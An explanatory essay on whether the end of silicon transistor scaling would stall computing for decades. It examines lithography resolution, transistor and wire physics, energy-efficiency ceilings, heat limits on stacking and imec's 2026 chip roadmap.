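# Whether the end of silicon chip scaling would stall computing for decades

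## The argument and what it assumes

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches that compute by turning on and off. For sixty years, chipmakers have improved computers mainly by shrinking transistors and fitting more of them onto each chip. Transistors are made of atoms, so they can't shrink forever. One argument is that computing will then stagnate, perhaps for decades, until somebody finds a new material or design, much as electric cars stagnated for about a century until the lithium-ion battery.

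### What shrinking did for computers

The transistors in today's processors have three terminals, the source, the drain and the gate. A voltage on the gate lets current flow from source to drain, and without that voltage the current stops. imec's *Transistors*, an introduction by the Belgian chip research centre, compares the device to a valve, in which a little pressure at one point controls a much larger flow. On and off stand for 1 and 0, and designers wire transistors together into the logic circuits that make up a processor.

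Chipmakers print these circuits by lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, shine light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, develop the layer and etch the pattern into the wafer, imec explains. The machine's optics shrink the image on its way to the wafer, like a slide projector in reverse, according to *Lithography principles*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines. The minimum line spacing in a single exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics take in. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) gives this minimum as half the wavelength divided by the aperture. For the best machines using 193-nanometre light, that is about 71 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet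 lithography, or EUV, which uses 13.5-nanometre light and entered mass production in 2019, reduces it to about 20 nanometres. The newer High-NA EUV machines, which have wider optics, reduce it to about 12.

Smaller transistors were cheaper because more of them shared the cost of the same piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that in simple circuits, the cost per component fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of components. But adding too many made more of the finished chips defective, which pushed the cost per component back up. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Gordon Moore observed that this number was doubling every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

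That is the original form of Moore's law, which includes cost. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to WikiChip, an online chip encyclopedia. Most people now use the name for the number of transistors on a chip, regardless of cost.

The reason smaller transistors were also faster and cooler came nine years after Moore's article. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, asked what happens if engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ, and divide the voltage by κ as well. (They also have to raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ.) The current then falls by κ. So does the capacitance, which is the amount of charge the circuit must move, per volt, each time it switches. The rest is arithmetic:

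- Switching delay is voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it falls by κ and the circuit runs faster.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- Area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

Dennard scaling refers to this constant power per area. In Rieger's example of a typical generation, each side of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former length, so κ is about 1.4. The circuit runs 40 per cent faster on half the power. It also costs half as much, provided a square millimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before. Together, these changes multiply performance per watt per dollar by 5.6.

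Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes, a factor of five apart, and the measured curves matched once they rescaled them. But the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off did not scale. It grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. In 1974 Dennard and colleagues described this as something designers would have to accept. By the early 2000s designers could no longer accept it, and voltages nearly stopped falling. Power per area on the hottest chips peaked at around 100 watts per square centimetre, by Rieger's figures, more than the filament of a household light bulb gives off.

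Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* separates the two laws by saying that Moore never described how extra transistors would turn into extra performance. That is nearly right, though one sentence in his 1965 article says that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard's group supplied the explanation. Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. This holds better for the decades before 2005 than for the years since. On Rieger's data, density went on nearly doubling every two years up to 2019, while designers kept the heat down by holding clock speeds steady, spreading work over several slower processor cores and switching off parts of the chip.

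The term "node" also causes confusion. A node is a generation of chipmaking process, and its name used to be a real length, roughly that of the transistor's gate. The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, traces how node names and gate lengths diverged from the mid-1990s: the "130-nanometre" node had 70-nanometre gates, and Intel's "22-nanometre" node had 26-nanometre ones. At the "5-nanometre" node, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, called the contacted poly pitch, is 48 nanometres. Node names therefore make the end of shrinking look closer than it is. The name "1-nanometre" suggests transistors about five silicon atoms wide, but the transistors on such a chip would be much larger.

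### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Lithography will stop printing smaller transistors on silicon within a few decades.
2. Progress in computing depends on that shrinking.
3. No other material or design is ready to take over.
4. Replacements for a mature technology take decades to arrive, as the lithium-ion battery did.

If all of this is true, computing faces a long stall. The argument has no standard statement, but Splitting Infinity's blog essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* comes close. It predicts that progress in chips will end in perhaps 30 years, and it reviews optical, analog, superconducting and quantum computing without finding a likely successor. An alternative that beat silicon would be a "trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up". However, the essay doesn't compare chips to electric cars or lithium-ion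 batteries, and it describes an end state more than a long wait for a breakthrough.

Few people dispute that transistors will eventually stop shrinking. According to Physics World, Gordon Moore saw no way around the fundamental limits. People disagree about when it will happen, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting the date. In his 1975 paper, Moore himself expected the trend to reach its limits around 1985. The physics of small transistors helps establish how small they can get. Industry roadmaps show when chipmakers expect to reach that limit, and the accuracy of earlier roadmaps helps show how far to trust the current ones.

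The premise that computing depends on shrinking is much more doubtful, and it has already been partly tested. Dennard scaling failed around 2005, and the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to industry estimates in *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 essay in *Asterisk*. Measurements of computing since then show how much of the earlier progress continued without those two benefits. They cannot settle what would happen if shrinking ended, because transistor density kept rising throughout.

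When scaling ends also depends on what counts as scaling. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international roadmap, told Samuel Moore in 2020 that lithography would reach its limit around 2029 and that after that "the way forward is to stack". Stacking transistors in layers fits more of them over each square millimetre without making any of them smaller. Someone who counts stacking as scaling will therefore put its end later than someone who counts only printed dimensions, even if they agree on every fact.

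Whether a replacement is ready depends on what counts as ready. Researchers have made working switches from many materials, but Asterisk points out that a single transistor in a laboratory is far from hundreds of billions on a mass-produced chip. Some prototypes are much closer to mass production than others. For instance, Design & Reuse's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026) describes a way to build transistors from atom-thin materials on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced factories use. The method, which imec, ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC presented in June 2026, achieved a contacted poly pitch (the spacing between transistor gates) of 50 nanometres, close to that of the 5-nanometre node. This is evidence about manufacture, but not much evidence about whether a whole processor made this way would beat a silicon one.

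The claim that replacements take decades is based on the history of the electric car, earlier changes in computing hardware and other technologies. Even if it is true, whether computing stalls for decades also depends on when work on the replacement begins. If work on a successor begins in year S and takes L years, and shrinking ends in year E, the wait is S + L − E years, or zero if the successor arrives first. EUV is a small example. imec received the first demonstration machine in 2006, after a decade of research, and mass production began in 2019, so development took about 23 years. The resolution of the older machines stopped improving in 2012. The gap was seven years because work on EUV had started long before anyone needed it. EUV improves silicon manufacturing rather than replacing silicon, so its 23 years do not indicate how long a new material would need. But the same subtraction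 applies, and an argument based only on L will overstate the stall.

### What would count as a stall

"Stall" can mean that transistor density stops rising, that price-performance (the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys) levels off, or that what computers can do stops improving. The argument needs an extra step to get from its premises, which are mostly about density, to the worry, which is mostly about what computers can do.

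Software can let computers do more even when transistor density stays the same. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises one of the central calculations in a language model so that the chip fetches data from memory less often. It tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with no change to the chips' transistors, according to an essay in Asterisk. The essay notes that this result was unusually favourable, since the calculation accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of most training runs. Software savings may also run out, and models of AI progress can help estimate how long they could last.

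Splitting Infinity defines the end of progress as the point where the real cost of useful computing stops falling, yet it predicts a period of falling prices after chips stop improving. Manufacturers everywhere would catch up with the best technology in about ten years, monopolies would break up, and buyers could keep the same hardware for decades.

Here, a plateau means a period of years in which a stated measure of a technology barely improves. The measure must be stated because one of these measures can stall while another improves. Between 2012 and 2019, the resolution of printing machines in mass production was on a plateau, but transistor density kept rising because engineers found ways to build up one fine pattern from several coarser exposures. An enabling breakthrough is a single invention without which a plateau would have continued and after which progress resumed. By that definition,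 EUV was an enabling breakthrough for resolution, but not for density over those years, because density had never stopped rising.

### The view that computing will change its physical basis again

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known opponent of the stall argument, accepts its opening premise that chip scaling will end. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that this would hardly matter. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time of the essay. Over that period the machines went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. On his account,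 Moore's law describes only the fifth of these technologies.

Kurzweil's explanation uses the S-curve, a pattern of slow start, fast improvement and levelling off that many technologies are said to follow. Each physical basis for computing has its own S-curve. When one levels off, another takes over, and the chain of curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. The standard example is the vacuum tube. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold the vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. For the sixth basis, Kurzweil proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

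Others reach a similar conclusion without expecting a new physical basis for computing. *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel's essay for the OECD, agrees that transistors are reaching physical limits but calls fears of stagnating computer power premature, because innovation in computer systems continues. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says the law is over and thinks its end opens up new opportunities. Both deny that computing depends on shrinking transistors, whereas Kurzweil objects more to the idea that replacements arrive decades late.

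In Kurzweil's proposed mechanism, better computers help engineers design the next ones, so knowledge of how to build computers, W, grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar, V. If V is in turn proportional to W, both grow exponentially, and rising investment makes them grow even faster. The problem is the assumption that V stays proportional to W, which means that new knowledge always turns into faster machines at the same rate. The equations contain no term for a physical limit or for the delay in moving from one technology to the next, which are the two things in dispute.

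The remaining evidence is the historical record, which is limited because five physical bases give only four transitions. The next transition has not come on Kurzweil's schedule, but this counts against the date more than the theory, since silicon kept improving past 2019 and nothing had to replace it. The chart also might not reveal a plateau. It plots forty-nine machines over a century, or about one every two years, so a pause of five or ten years would appear as a few points slightly below the line on a graph that spans many powers of ten.

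## What physics says about how far silicon can go

Kurzweil's equations have no term for a physical limit, but silicon has limits on how finely a machine can print, how short a switch can be, how thin a wire can be, how little energy an operation can use and how much heat a chip can give off. Chips will not reach all of these limits at the same size.

### Printing

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is

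half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the illumination and other details of the process, and ASML gives its physical minimum as 0.25. That minimum comes from interference. When two beams cross, each tilted from the vertical by an angle θ, they produce bright lines λ/(2 sin θ) apart, where λ is the wavelength. In an EUV machine, the numerical aperture (NA) is the sine of the steepest angle the optics can deliver. The closest possible lines are therefore λ/(2NA) apart, and half that spacing is 0.25 × λ/NA.

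For EUV light of 13.5 nanometres, the equation gives:

| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k₁ ≈ 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| 0.55 (High-NA) | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |
| 0.75 (proposed) | 4.5 nm | about 6 nm |

The spacings of 20 and 12 nanometres given earlier are full pitches, twice the values in the middle column. The right-hand column is closer to what machines achieve. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* puts the 0.33 machines at around 13 nanometres and ASML puts High-NA at 8, and both figures correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. The last row assumes a 0.75 machine would reach the same k₁. Such "Hyper-NA" machines were still at the planning stage when Hogan described them in *Turning another EUVL resolution knob* (2025).

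No aperture in a vacuum can exceed 1, so this wavelength cannot print a half-pitch below 3.4 nanometres in one exposure. Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues came fairly close to that limit in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024), printing lines with a half-pitch of 5 nanometres. By the stripe formula, that corresponds to an aperture of about 0.68. They split a beam of EUV light from a particle accelerator and used two mirrors to make the halves cross on a wafer. This method makes only repeating lines, at one spacing per device, so it could not print a circuit. But it shows that light of this wavelength, and at least one light-sensitive coating (a "resist"), can form patterns finer than any production machine can print.

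Light also arrives in separate photons, and the number that lands on a small patch of resist varies at random. If the average is N, the typical deviation is √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the average. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) points out that each EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much as a photon of 193-nanometre light, so the same absorbed energy means one-fourteenth as many photons. According to the industry site SemiWiki, a typical absorbed dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre comes to 54 photons on a square 2 nanometres across and 14 on a square 1 nanometre across. The typical deviation is then 14 per cent on the larger square and 27 per cent on the smaller. This variation gives lines ragged edges, and occasionally makes two lines touch or one break. A chip has billions of features, so even a very low failure rate per feature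 is enough to ruin it.

Printing smaller features with smooth edges takes much more light. Mack (2019), in *Metrics for stochastic scaling in EUV lithography*, shows that edge roughness is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose and to the feature size to the power 3/2. Roughness depends on feature size because the resist smooths out noise by averaging over a small volume, which has to shrink with the feature. If engineers halve the feature size and change nothing else, roughness rises by a factor of 2.8. They then need eight times the dose to restore the original roughness, so each wafer takes eight times as long to expose unless the light source gets brighter.

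The resist also adds noise. An absorbed photon knocks out an electron, which sets off a cascade of slower electrons that cause much of the chemical change. Mack estimates that the randomness of this chemistry adds at best about half as much noise as the photons do, and with some resists several times as much. At high doses the reactive molecules start to run out, and extra light may even make the edges worse. The cascade also spreads sideways and blurs the pattern. Kharazi, Fomichev and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography*, call roughness and blur a fundamental constraint on further shrinking. However, they also propose simulating the cascade on a quantum computer to find resists that blur less. "Fundamental" therefore seems too strong, since the size of the blur depends on the material, which chemists can change.

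Transistors today are farther apart than printing requires. A half-pitch of 8 nanometres means a line every 16 nanometres, while the gates at the "5-nanometre" node are 48 nanometres apart.

### The switch

The distance from one gate to the next has to fit one gate, one metal contact and two insulating spacers. In an analysis of where logic chips are heading, SemiWiki explains that contacts and spacers have little room to shrink, because shrinking them adds unwanted resistance and capacitance. Further reductions therefore have to come mostly from shortening the gate, and leakage determines how short it can be.

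A transistor is off when an energy barrier under the gate keeps electrons in the source. Some electrons always have enough heat energy to get over the barrier. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor can cut this leakage at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts on the gate, so cutting it 100,000-fold takes at least 300 millivolts, however small the transistor is. This is why engineers could not keep lowering voltages as Dennard scaling required. A short gate makes the leakage worse, because the electric field from the drain reaches under the gate and lowers the barrier.

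A transistor can work with a shorter gate if its channel is thinner and the gate wraps around it, so that no electron is far from the gate. By SemiWiki's figures, a flat transistor with a gate on one side needs a gate about 30 nanometres long. The newer fin design, with a gate on three sides, and the nanosheet or nanoribbon design, with a gate all the way round, can use shorter gates because their channels are about 5 nanometres thick.

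Intel has gone further in the laboratory, building working transistors with 6-nanometre gates and silicon ribbons 3 nanometres thick, according to the trade journalist Dave Lammers's report from a 2024 device conference. The gate is twice as long as the channel is thick. At that ratio, a channel 5 to 6 nanometres thick needs a gate 10 to 12 nanometres long, and practical gate lengths level off at about 12 nanometres.

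Thinner channels would allow shorter gates, but a factory has to make billions of them nearly identical. Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys explained at the same conference why fins could not get much thinner. Etching typically makes their width vary by 0.6 nanometres. If engineers aim for less than about 5.5 nanometres, some fins come out below 3.5 and may collapse. Ribbons can be thinner because manufacturers grow them layer by layer, which keeps the variation below 0.2 nanometres. But in Intel's experiments, electrons in ribbons thinner than 3 nanometres scattered off the surfaces and moved less freely.

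Channels made from sheets less than a nanometre thick might allow gates of about 5 nanometres. SemiWiki estimates that the distance between gates could then fall from about 50 nanometres to about 30. Combined with CFETs, which stack the two transistor types one on top of the other, the closer spacing would raise density from under 300 million transistors per square millimetre to about 1,500 million. Most of that fivefold gain would come from stacking, since closer gates alone would raise density only 1.7 times.

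Electrons can also go through a barrier instead of over it, an effect called quantum tunnelling. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, used it to work out the smallest possible switch. They reduced the transistor to two wells with a barrier between them, where an electron in one well means 0 and an electron in the other means 1. Let the barrier have height E and width a. Then:

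- The chance that heat carries the electron over the barrier is e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.
- The chance that it tunnels through is roughly e^(−2a√(2mE)/ħ), where m is the electron's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

When the combined chance of the electron hopping over the barrier or tunnelling through it reaches one half, the electron is equally likely to be in either well and the switch stores no information. If the barrier is wider than about 5 nanometres, tunnelling hardly matters and the lowest workable barrier is kT ln 2. Below 5 nanometres, tunnelling makes up a growing share of the leak, so engineers have to raise the barrier and each switching operation uses more energy.

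Zhirnov and colleagues calculated the minimum size by putting the energy kT ln 2 into Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, which gives ħ/√(2mE), or about 1.5 nanometres. That is a sixth of the 9-nanometre gate that the 2001 industry roadmap expected by 2016. The theoretical room for shrinking is much larger when measured by area. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, uses about 10,000 square nanometres of silicon per transistor, more than 4,000 times the area of a square 1.5 nanometres across.

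A chip packed that tightly would be too hot to run. Zhirnov and colleagues calculate that its switches, at full speed, would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, against about 6,000 at the surface of the sun. They conclude that heat will stop the scaling of switches before size does. Their model applies to any device that stores a bit by moving an electron across a barrier and then discards the energy, including one built from carbon nanotubes or atom-thin sheets. Such a device could get closer to the limit than silicon does, but could not exceed it.

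### Wires

Shrinking does not help the wires that carry signals between transistors the way it helps the transistors themselves. A wire's delay is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. Resistance is proportional to length divided by cross-sectional area. Capacitance is roughly proportional to length, and for a given length it hardly changes as wires shrink.

Suppose engineers divide a wire's width, height and length by κ, as Dennard's rules do for transistors. The wire's resistance rises by a factor of κ, because its cross-section falls by κ² and its length only by κ. Its capacitance falls by κ, so its delay stays the same while the transistors on either end get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip does not get shorter, so its resistance and delay both rise by κ².

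Very thin wires are slower still because their resistance is higher. Electrons scatter off the surfaces of the copper and the boundaries between its crystal grains. Each wire also needs a lining to keep the copper from spreading into the insulator, and because the lining doesn't thin in proportion to the wire, copper fills a smaller share of the space. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), part of the industry's international roadmap, describes the rise in resistance as exponential. It projected that clock speeds would peak at about 3.5 gigahertz in 2025 and fall to 2.9 by 2034, largely because of this resistance.

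Engineers can make a wire thicker to lower its resistance, but then fewer wires fit. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that metal wires can be fast or dense, but not both. Chipmakers therefore use some of each. In 2000 a chip had four layers of equally spaced wiring, and by 2014 chips had up to 16 layers, with the widest spacing 32 times the narrowest. Designers also break up long wires with amplifying gates called repeaters. Markov reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80 per cent of all gates in high-performance chips, so a large share of the transistors gained by shrinking only relayed signals.

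### Energy per operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which halves the number of possible states and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must take up at least that much, in the form of heat equal to kT ln 2. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is

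1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012, according to Markov. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation with 16-bit numbers, roughly 240 million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. That ratio greatly overstates the remaining room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits and each bit needs far more energy than the limit to be reliable. With an energy barrier of only kT ln 2, heat would flip each stored bit half the time. A barrier of 40 kT reduces the chance to about 4 in 10¹⁸.

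Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to find a more realistic ceiling in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors.) They asked how many operations on 4-bit numbers a chip could ever perform per joule, taking into account three ways it uses energy.

The first is switching. They allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, which is roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit and leaves a margin for reliability. (They give that limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the error is small compared with the width of their range.) A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

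The second use of energy is charging the wires. This energy equals the capacitance per metre times the length of each wire, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that capacitance per metre could fall by at most a factor of ten, although it had barely changed since 2007. They assume an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in 2023.

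Leakage is the third factor, and the paper ultimately leaves it out. With older flat transistors, a chip as large as the H100 would have leaked about 520 watts, but fins cut this to roughly a hundredth of a watt. Leakage would matter again if designers lowered the voltage too far. In one set of circuits that the paper cites, total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts, and below that, leakage added more energy than the lower voltage saved.

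With every value at the middle of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which together would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from across each range. This gives a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in many draws one component uses so much energy that it dominates the total. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or from about 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

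To compare this with the H100, they assume that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling then becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, the roughly 7.6 doublings needed to reach the ceiling would take about 21 years from 2023, until the mid-2040s. Allowing for the standard deviation, the date could fall anywhere from the late 2030s to about 2050.

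Manufacturing improvements since the H100 have used up little of this room. TSMC's N2 process, which the company scheduled for volume production in late 2025, needs 30 per cent less power than the previous generation, according to Lammers. That makes it 1.4 times as efficient, which is half a doubling. At 30 per cent per generation, better transistors alone would take 15 generations to reach the ceiling. At the 11 per cent that IRDS projected in 2020, they would take more than 40. Efficiency can therefore double every 2.7 years only if chip designs improve too. Designers do have waste to remove, since Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplication itself requires.

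The ceiling also limits price-performance, because electricity costs money. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the power to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware became free and electricity stayed at the same price, the cost of an operation could fall elevenfold, then another 200-fold as efficiency reached its limit, or roughly 2,000-fold in all. For now, then, the price of the chip matters far more than the energy ceiling.

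### Heat and stacking

If transistors cannot get much smaller, chipmakers can stack them in layers, as Paolo Gargini, the roadmap's chair, proposed. But every layer produces heat, which has to leave through the same outer surface.

The H100 gives off 700 watts from 8.14 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Ten such layers stacked together would give off 860 watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov and colleagues put the practical limit of known cooling methods at several hundred. The best experiment they cite, which forced water through tiny channels cut into the silicon, removed 790 watts per square centimetre. Cooling the chip below room temperature does not solve the problem, because refrigeration also takes energy and, in their calculation, raises the total energy per operation.

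Once a chip reaches its cooling limit, the computation each square centimetre can do per second equals the watts it can shed times the operations it gets from each joule, so adding layers does not directly increase it. Layers still help indirectly, because a chip with more transistors can run each of them more slowly and at a lower voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switch to a quarter. Markov reports that circuits running close to the lowest usable voltage may need 100 times less energy, although they are much slower. IRDS expected this kind of trade-off, projecting that in 2034, with stacking under way, a chip held to the same power per area would average only 0.8 gigahertz.

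Memory is easier to stack than logic because only a small part of it is active at any moment, and flash memory with 96 layers was already in volume production in 2020. Stacking also shortens wires, but Markov shows that the benefit for speed is moderate. When a large computation is divided among many small processors, signals take time to travel between them. If the computation has T steps, the time it takes is at least about the cube root of T with processors on a flat surface, and at least about the fourth root with processors filling a volume. For a trillion steps, even an unlimited number of layers would lower the minimum only from about 10,000 time units to about 1,000.

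### Why limits have often proved loose

Engineers have passed several "fundamental" limits before, though Markov's main example is weaker than it looks. By a standard formula, 193-nanometre light should not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, yet manufacturers used it from the 45-nanometre node through to the 14-nanometre node. But node names are not real dimensions, and Markov's formula is twice as strict as the one with k₁ at 0.25. The true minimum for the best machines of that kind is a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. That limit applies to a single exposure, and no single exposure ever beat it. Chipmakers got below it by exposing the same layer more than once.

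The insulation under the gate is a better example. By the 22-nanometre node it was only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through it. Engineers could not make it thinner, so they changed the shape of the transistor to a fin, which works with thicker insulation. In both cases the physics was correct, but the predicted limit rested on an avoidable assumption. Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre node, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

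Limits that rest on very few assumptions are hard to get around, but they are often too distant to be useful. Markov cites two calculations from basic constants of physics that would give Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, while the industry's own estimate in 2014 was 10 to 20 years. The ceiling of Ho and colleagues lies in between, and is close enough to matter within a few decades. It assumes that the chip is digital, stores bits as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and throws away the energy of each switch. Someone might avoid these assumptions. Reversible computing, for instance, would recover some of that energy. The ceiling is still a serious constraint on the silicon chips that companies now make, because changing the transistor's shape alone would not remove it.

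These equations leave out price, which may limit scaling before physics does. A machine with a numerical aperture of 0.75 is physically possible, and Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, reports that ASML expects chipmakers to need one by around the second half of the 2030s. But ASML has not committed to making it. Bits&Chips reports that the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors ASML would go ahead if customers needed the machine and "when the business case makes sense".

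## Industry roadmaps and how earlier ones fared

Developing a new chipmaking machine or transistor can take ten years or more, so chipmakers and their suppliers plan together far in advance. Their plans, called roadmaps, list the designs, dimensions and dates of nodes that no factory can yet make. A roadmap is partly a forecast and partly a set of targets, and the companies that write it have products to sell. It is still the best public evidence of when engineers expect shrinking to end, and anyone can check older roadmaps against what happened.

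### imec's 2026 roadmap

imec draws up its roadmap for processor chips in cooperation with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia, AMD and ASML, and it issued a new version in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives two real dimensions for each node. One is the contacted poly pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. The other is the height of a standard cell, which is one of the ready-made blocks of transistors that designers assemble into a processor. ("Height" here is a distance across the surface of the chip, like the height of a letter on a page.) The A in the later node names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is the "1.4-nanometre" node.

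| Node | Year | Contacted poly pitch | Cell height | Wiring tracks per cell | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 1,950 nm² |

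The pitch reaches 42 nanometres around 2030 and stays there for three nodes. A2 follows A3 around 2041, when imec expects atom-thin materials to start replacing silicon in the transistor's channel. That date comes from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), which explains the slide that imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented in May.

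Multiplying pitch by cell height gives a rough measure of the area a piece of logic occupies. This area falls from 6,336 to 1,950 square nanometres between N2 and A3, so 3.25 times as much logic fits in the same space. That is 1.7 doublings in 12 years, or one every seven years. At the old pace of one every two years, there would have been six doublings, a 64-fold gain.

Less than half of this gain, counted in doublings, comes from printing features closer together. The height of a cell is the number of tracks (the parallel lines along which wires cross it) times the distance between them. It falls from 132 nanometres at N2, with 6 tracks 22 nanometres apart, to about 50 nanometres at A3, with 3 tracks about 17 nanometres apart. Halving the number of tracks doubles the density. Closer wires multiply it by 1.3 and closer gates by 1.2, so finer printing alone would give a factor of 1.6 in 12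 years.

Pitch times height also overstates progress in some ways. Real cells all have the same height, but their width depends on what they do. The measure leaves out memory, and Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* that the memory cells built into processors had already stopped shrinking by the 3-nanometre node. It also leaves out the price of a finished wafer, the speed of the transistors, and heat, which Tom's Hardware expects to rise in proportion to transistor density. But the measure can also understate progress, because it doesn't count gains from putting several chips in one package, where chipmakers now look for much of their progress.

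### Nanosheets, backside power and CFETs

To get from six tracks to three, engineers have to rearrange the transistors and their wiring.

N2 chips use nanosheet transistors, in which current flows through a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. Designers can make the sheets wide where they need more current, or narrow where they want to save power. imec expects chipmakers to use nanosheets through the A10 node.

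The next change is to the power supply. In most chips, power enters from the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. This loses energy, and the power wires take up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery brings power in through the back of the wafer instead. Intel's version connects to the transistors' contacts, while TSMC's connects directly to the source and drain, which is harder to make but saves more space. One drawback is that metal now covers the side of the chip that normally sheds heat. When imec presented an earlier roadmap in 2022, it said the metal conducts heat well enough to limit the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. Chips with nanosheets can use either arrangement, but imec seems to regard backside power as necessary for later designs.

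The CFET comes next. Logic circuits need both n-type transistors, which a high gate voltage turns on, and p-type transistors, which a low one turns on. Nanosheet chips place the two types side by side with a gap between them, while a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking shrinks logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent. Imec plans for a gradual saving, with A7 cells taking up 18 per cent less area and A3 cells 53 per cent less area than A10 cells.

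imec's September 2026 article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two main ways to build a CFET. In the monolithic method, engineers carve both transistors out of one tall stack of layers in a single sequence of steps. Such deep, narrow structures are hard to etch, fill and coat. In the sequential method, engineers make the bottom and top transistors separately, each with its own masks. The steps are simpler, but they have to do some of them twice and flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the two sides hard to align. imec thinks the monolithic method will reach factories sooner.

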